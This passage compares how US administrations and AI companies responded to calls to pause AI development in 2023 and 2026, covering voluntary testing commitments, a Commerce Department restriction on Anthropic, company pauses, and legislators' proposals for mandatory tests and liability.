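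Cory Booker's 2023 objection that no body existed to enforce a pause had become weaker after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic in June. Trump's side argued that the government should not slow the companies, rather than that it was unable to.

Both administrations received a request about the pace of development and produced a voluntary text about how companies should test and control their models, but neither text would require a company to delay a model. Biden's came four months after the pause letter, and Trump's came 17 days after Amodei's essay. Unlike the 2023 commitments, Trump's accord includes outside auditors, a board committee and, since December, deadlines.

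In 2023 Pichai said he saw no effective way to pause without governments, but in 2026 Sacks told the companies to go ahead and pause without them. None of the leading developers had agreed to pause in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work, but separately and for weeks at a time.

Individual legislators had moved further than the leaders of either party in Congress. In 2023 Josh Hawley preferred to let people sue. On the day of the accord he published an article in The Washington Post calling for mandatory national security tests before companies deploy a model, and he still planned a liability bill.
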